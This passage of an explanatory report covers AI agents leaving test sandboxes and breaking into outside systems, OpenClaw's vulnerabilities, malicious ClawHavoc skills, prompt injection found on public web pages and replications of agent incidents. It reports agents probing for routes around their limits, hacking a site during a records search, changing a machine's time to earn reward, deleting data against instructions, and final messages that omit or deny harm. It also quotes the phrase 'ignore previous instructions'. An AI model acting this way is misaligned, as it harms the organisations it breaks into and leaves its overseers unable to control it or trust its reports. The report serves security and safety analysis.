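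An allowlist can't compensate for a flaw in the gateway that enforces it. OpenAI's answer is to use two layers of network control that don't depend on each other. If each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a flaw that an agent can find, and the flaws are independent, both layers fail together 1 time in 10,000. But the second layer adds almost no protection if both rely on the same faulty software. The agents used several previously unknown flaws in one product, which suggests that this possibility deserves some attention.

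Tighter limits can also make agents look harder for ways around them. OpenAI found that models most often searched their surroundings for other routes when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. An operator who cuts off the internet should therefore check that the task is possible without it and give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

### The argument over the cause

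Some security practitioners were unimpressed by the summer's disclosures. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Snehal Antani, the head of Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his company had seen similar breakouts in 2019. An early version of its agent, running on his co-founder's home network, had found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it scan systems beyond that network. Antani accused the AI companies of "fear-mongering".

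Evan Peña of the security start-up Armadin said one of its agents had tried to break out of a virtual machine because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind it. His team had to learn to add guardrails and rules of engagement. Practitioners like him were surprised that AI companies lacked the internal controls to see such behaviour as it happened. Horizon3.ai and Armadin both sell security built on AI agents, so they benefit if customers believe the problem is familiar and that specialists have learned to manage it.

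Others who don't sell the same products also blame the AI companies. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, called the security of the sandboxes "extremely lax" in the Associated Press's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). He thinks the agents did what their training rewarded. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, described the Hugging Face attack as negligence rather than the work of a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, so his criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry.

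Those on the other side of the argument emphasise what the models did once something blocked them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent with a goal may decide that the reward justifies hacking, deception or rule-breaking. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that an AI system willing to bend the rules could contact a cloud computing company and find ways to run on outside machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Both predictions go well beyond what the agents did in July.

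OpenAI's training records are better evidence that the models' own tendencies matter. In one task, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. This is compatible with Misra's remark that agents did what they were trained to do, which puts the responsibility on the company but also means that the model was already inclined to look for ways around its limits before the test.

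Anthropic's cases support the same conclusion. All three models had an unintended connection and a false statement in the prompt, but one stopped after identifying its target as real and another did not. A network failure alone can't explain that difference.

In *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, published by Axios on 3 October, Sabin (2026) emphasises the weakness of the targets. She describes agents that used stolen logins and exposed keys, much as human hackers have done for decades, but faster and on a larger scale. Jack Cable, a co-founder of the security company Corridor, worked with Transluce, an AI research organisation, on a report about agents that targeted government websites in the United States and Canada. He called the attacks he had studied "quite rudimentary". Michael Morgenstern of DayBlink Consulting told Sabin that none of the attacks were new, but that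 one person with AI could now run them at scale.

Sabin concludes that the usual defences still work: replacing leaked credentials, fixing known flaws and closing services that should not be public. This fits Anthropic's break-ins well, since those models relied on weak passwords and similar openings, but only partly fits the Hugging Face attack, where the agents also discovered previously unknown flaws.

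The same report describes an agent that ran into obstacles while looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s and began testing the website for security flaws. Cable found it "quite concerning" that this happened at all. Lowenstein Sandler's review of the July and August disclosures had found such behaviour only in cyber security tests, but the divorce search shows that it can also happen during the kind of task an office might give an agent.

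Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* emphasizes the role of the internet itself. Its standard protocols, public documentation and open code let unrelated systems work together, and they also let an agent read and use what it finds there without human help. This explains why internet access gives an agent so much power, but not why some agents attacked and most did not.

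There is sharper disagreement about who is to blame than about what to do. Antani and Peña both recommend treating agents as insider threats, with limited permissions and a log of every action on the network. These precautions would be unnecessary if agents stayed within their limits by themselves. OpenAI, which accepts that its model misbehaved, has also put much of its effort into networks and isolation. Whoever is responsible, it is safer for an organisation deploying an agent to assume that the agent may try to get past its limits.

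### What companies choose to disclose

Most of these cases became public because a company published them. Anthropic's first three would probably have stayed unknown otherwise, since the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned at the time, in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

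According to Sabin, OpenAI said on 1 October that it had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing. AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had gone outside the limits of their tests. Many of the newly reported cases involved publicly available databases and websites, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

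Outsiders have also found agent activity before the companies described it publicly. In September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers began finding more such sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Researchers put the number of additional sites at 12 or more, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Such searches can find only what agents leave in public.

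Selective disclosure makes the problem look smaller than it is, but omitting uneventful runs can exaggerate it. A reader may learn that 700 agents attacked without learning that tens of thousands of others were running. Nobody can calculate how often agents with internet access cause such incidents without knowing how many runs were connected.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. One commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted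 investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, under a new law if necessary.

On 9 October, after Anthropic's latest disclosure, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary reports. A company can meet the notification requirement without telling the public how the incident happened or how many other runs went as planned.

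## Agents in everyday use on the open internet

Most of the agents in the companies' incidents were taking tests. Elsewhere, people use agents to answer messages, write code and manage money, usually without keeping records that outsiders can study. Evidence about these agents comes from software audits, web scans and reports of incidents.

### The access OpenClaw users gave

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent with the long list of vulnerabilities, is the best-documented case. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it as a weekend project in November 2025. It spread rapidly after it was last renamed in late January 2026, and Li and colleagues put its monthly users at more than 3 million by late April.

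Users install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their own computers and send it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging service. It can run commands, change files and contact websites, with all the privileges of the user's account. It stores the keys to the user's other services in an unencrypted file. OpenClaw therefore has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

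OpenClaw asks for approval before some actions, such as deleting a file. Users can also choose to "allow always" for a type of action. According to Li and colleagues, Microsoft's security assessment found that most users did so for convenience. The Frontier Model Forum worried that people would approve requests without reading them, but many OpenClaw users apparently stopped receiving the requests.

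### Published vulnerabilities

Some of OpenClaw's flaws are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw accepted instructions over a connection meant for programs on the same computer, and it treated anything that arrived that way as legitimate. Browsers don't block web pages from opening this kind of connection, so a malicious page could use it too. OpenClaw also set no limit on repeated guesses from the same machine. An attacker could therefore steal the agent's login token and take control of the agent just by getting the user to visit a page.

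Another flaw, CVE-2026-29607, was in the approval system. When a user chose "allow always" for a command that contained a second command, OpenClaw saved the approval for only the outer one. An attacker could then replace the inner command and run it without a new approval request.

Both attacks exploit ordinary programming mistakes and don't depend on fooling the model. Programmers can correct these mistakes in the usual ways, which fits Cosgrove's argument that agents mostly inherit old risks. But an attacker gains much more by taking over a program that can read the user's mail and run commands than by taking over a calculator.

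Li and colleagues also cite checks from late March that found about 500,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them, or about 3 per cent, through known flaws. These figures are second-hand, and it is unknown how many of the vulnerable copies were attacked.

### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can add abilities by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code, from a marketplace called ClawHub. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 (about 12 per cent) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

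A typical ClawHavoc skill offered to summarise YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. Its professional-looking instructions told the user to install another program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected file, which antivirus software can't scan. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

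*ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, describes the trick as a development of "ClickFix", a technique older than AI agents in which criminals persuade people to run a harmful command themselves. An allowlist on the agent's traffic would not stop this if the user pasted the command into a separate window. It would have worked better against another skill that Koi found, a weather tool that read OpenClaw's file of keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

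Koi's figure of 341 malicious skills and Antiy CERT's figure of 1,184 are counts of different things, though many accounts, including that of Li and colleagues, say the first grew into the second as the investigation widened. Antiy CERT had reached its figure by 5 February, only days after Koi's first report, by counting every malicious package in ClawHub's upload history, including those the site had removed. Twelve accounts had uploaded all of these packages, and one of those accounts had uploaded 677. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender analysis that found malicious code in about 17 per cent of the early skills it covered.

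| Source | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February | All 2,857 on the site | 341 (12%) |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February | Those it analysed from the first few weeks | About 17% |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's upload history | 1,184 (no total given) |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) |

Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell by about a third because the marketplace grew faster. All four counts come from security vendors, and Koi released its own scanner with its audit. But Koi also published the names of all 341 skills, which let others check its work, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on the site were spreading Atomic Stealer.

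ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills and later added automatic checks. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes a skill that passed these checks. It posed as a data recovery tool, fetched coded data from an outside server and ran whatever the data contained. The server no longer responded, so Tencent simulated that part of the attack. The example still shows that checking skills at upload can miss harmful code that arrives later. Restrictions on the skill's outgoing traffic would still apply then.

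Download counts were also an unreliable guide to safety. Tencent reports that researchers at Silverfort, another security company, found a flaw that let anyone inflate a skill's download count. They used the flaw to push their own test skill to the top of the rankings. OpenClaw agents that chose skills for themselves favoured those with the most downloads, so an attacker could have reached agents whose owners had never looked at the marketplace.

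### Hostile instructions on public web pages

In hijacking experiments, researchers plant an attack where the agent is certain to read it. Two studies from 2026 looked for attacks that other people had already planted. The more detailed one, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". More than half of the matches were innocent, such as tutorials about prompt injection. After checking, the researchers were left with 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages.

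That is about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 200 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one such page roughly every 20 months. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and the rates were higher on sites such as job listings and shopping than on banking sites. An attacker who knows what an agent is likely to look up can also put the instruction there.

Most of the instructions were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues classified 15,387 of them, including some from two other search services, and many had more than one purpose:

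- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, most often by making it produce nonsense such as random numbers;
- 4,093 tried to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material;
- 3,096 tried to make it reveal that it was a bot;
- 1,521 tried to promote a product, source or job candidate;
- 13 tried to obtain private data.

The sites' own operators had written about 80 per cent of the instructions in the Common Crawl pages. Many of them were trying to keep AI systems away from their material, so they are more like the outsiders who need protection from agents than like criminals. Hidden text is a crude way to do this, and it may also interfere with agents that have a legitimate reason to be there.

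The researchers tested 100 different instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the embedded instructions in 3.9 per cent of runs when they received only the page's text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received the page's code, which often shows that a passage is hidden. Small models followed them most often, in 8 per cent of the text-only runs. Commercial models with unpublished weights followed them in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

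These figures measure whether a model followed an injected instruction while writing a summary, and most of the instructions would have done little damage. A full agent has tools and its own safeguards, so it could follow such instructions more or less often. In six runs, the model identified the injected instruction but still followed it, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove that the attack failed.

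Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar search of Common Crawl, which found pranks, advertising, attempts to deter AI systems and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious attempts looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting number, so the absolute increase is unknown.

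The security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint did find the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95 per cent of their cases. But repetition is weak evidence of organisation, because copying is easy and some of their most common templates appeared on only one or two sites.

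All of these searches could have missed the most dangerous pages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A careful attacker can show hostile text only to AI agents, or avoid the phrases researchers search for. None of these studies covers email, where an attacker can choose the victim.

### Browsers with built-in agents

Some web browsers now include an agent that can read pages and click on things for the user. The user may already be logged in to email and a bank in that browser, so instructions on a hostile page could direct the agent to either account.

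*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects reported agent incidents, 17 of which involved browser agents. Injected instructions caused 12 of those 17. One reported flaw was in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case offline, none of the five current models they tested repeated the failure at first. After they adjusted the set-up, an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, caused harm in at least five of its ten attempts. Newer models therefore seem to resist this attack better, though Google's experiments with adaptive attackers suggest that someone who kept revising it might still succeed.

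Developers don't claim to have a complete fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". He was discussing the AI features in Google's email and document services, but a browser agent may open the same emails. Forcepoint's researchers note that the damage from an injection grows with the agent's privileges, which gives organisations a reason to limit what a browser agent can access.

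Saved logins can also cause trouble without a hostile page. According to Wang and colleagues, Australia's government began an investigation in September 2026 because an OpenAI agent had entered official health websites, including one for Medicare statistics. The researchers built a replica of such a site, with a login for a restricted area saved in the browser. The models used the login to enter that area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 comparison runs without the hazard. An organisation could avoid this problem by giving its agents a separate browser profile with no saved logins.

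### Harm with no attacker

The Medicare case is typical of the harm people have reported. Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI system analysed 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 72 caused real harm in use, and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. Most of the rest came from developers' own tests.

Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only 2 of the 72 cases of real harm, and 62 of those 72 cases involved no attacker. AI models assigned these labels, so some may be wrong, but when another model relabelled the 72 cases, its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the originals in 66.

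In one case, an OpenClaw assistant was sorting through a long inbox. Its user had told it only to suggest emails for deletion. When the conversation became too long, the agent condensed it, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. In another case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

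Data loss was the most common harm, occurring in 32 of the 72 cases. An agent can delete a database or an inbox without being able to browse the web, so restricting its internet access would not have prevented many of these losses. Withholding the live database's password from the agent would have helped more.

The small number of known real-world cases does not show that injection is a minor problem. A company notices when its database disappears, but a user may not notice an agent quietly forwarding a document, so successful injections are probably less likely than accidental deletions to become public. The small number is also consistent with Google's finding that criminals had not yet adopted the advanced methods, so underreporting and limited criminal use may each partly explain it.

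### Rebuilding the reported incidents

News reports often blame an agent without establishing what caused its mistake. Wang and colleagues tested the reported causes by building two offline versions of an incident. One contains the hazard that the report blames, and the other is the same except that the hazard is missing. In the Replit case, for example, running the software's tests wipes the live database in the first version and a temporary one in the second. For a model *M*, a hazard *H* and a harm *h*, the effect of the hazard is

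*τ*(*M*) = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

where "do" means that the researchers set the condition themselves. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it, so the estimated effect is about 18 percentage points. Across the five current models, the rate of harm was 18 to 33 per cent with the hazard and at most 1 per cent without it.

The study's headline result is that it reproduced 89 per cent of its 108 replications, which covered 96 incidents. The conditions matter a great deal:

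- 57 reproduced in the main runs with current models;
- 23 reproduced only with older or weaker models;
- 16 reproduced only after changes, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a missing detail of the product;
- 12 did not reproduce.

A replication counted as successful if at least one run caused harm, and most had 15 runs in the first round. By a stricter statistical test, 32 of the 108 clearly supported the reported cause. The result therefore shows that most of these accidents can happen as described, but it doesn't mean an agent in the same position would usually cause one.

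The commercial products did somewhat better than the overall rates might suggest. The researchers ran OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval requests turned off, through ten cases of destructive actions. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all in the same case, where the agent copied photo files that were only placeholders for pictures stored online and then deleted the originals.

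Ordinary hazards were more dangerous than hostile instructions for all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 runs with untrusted instructions, but caused harm in 26 per cent of runs without an attacker. Malicious add-ons were even more dangerous. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in all three attempts, so the ClawHavoc trick can work on an agent as well as on its owner.

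The replications also provide some of the missing evidence on how controls affect agents' ability to complete tasks. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, and approved only those the task called for, none of the models caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 when it had no defence. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differed. Tracking where data came from also prevented all harm in the basic tests and let most tasks finish, although some attacks designed to get around it succeeded against two of the models.

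An easier measure was to attach a warning to the results of each tool the agent used. In a set of cases that the models had often failed, a warning that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures to 1 in 40 runs. It helped the other models less, and some still caused harm in more than half of their runs. Someone must also know about the hazard to write the warning, and in many of the original incidents nobody had thought of it.

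### Whether large losses are rare

People who consider the danger overstated can point out that few large losses have been confirmed, and the public record mostly supports them. The clearest large sum in Wang and colleagues' study is a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000. In their replication, the current models did not make that mistake, but an older, much smaller model did.

Tencent gives a larger figure, stating that ClawHavoc led to 247,693 installations and the theft of $2.3 million in cryptocurrency. It gives no source for either number, and it dates the campaign to January in one place and February in another. The number of installations is at least plausible, because it averages about 209 for each of the 1,184 skills, and Antiy CERT recorded a similar average of about 238 downloads for 60 skills that were still online (14,285 in total). However, Silverfort showed that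 anyone could inflate these counts, and downloading a skill did not infect a computer unless somebody also ran the extra program. The $2.3 million should not count as a confirmed loss until someone publishes evidence for it.

Some real losses are probably missing from the record. A person whose wallet is emptied by Atomic Stealer may never connect the theft with a skill they installed. Agents' own reports can also be unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful runs in the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm.

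Public reports can also exaggerate, both because uneventful runs go unreported and because some reports contain errors. Of the 253 reports that Wang and colleagues first collected, 76 needed correcting, usually in a number, date or model name. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

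The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has a reliable count of all the agents in use or the tasks they perform. OpenClaw alone had millions of users, so even several hundred serious losses could amount to a low rate. In Wang and colleagues' collection, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. More agents, riskier uses and closer press attention could each explain the increase, and the reports alone don't show how much each contributed.
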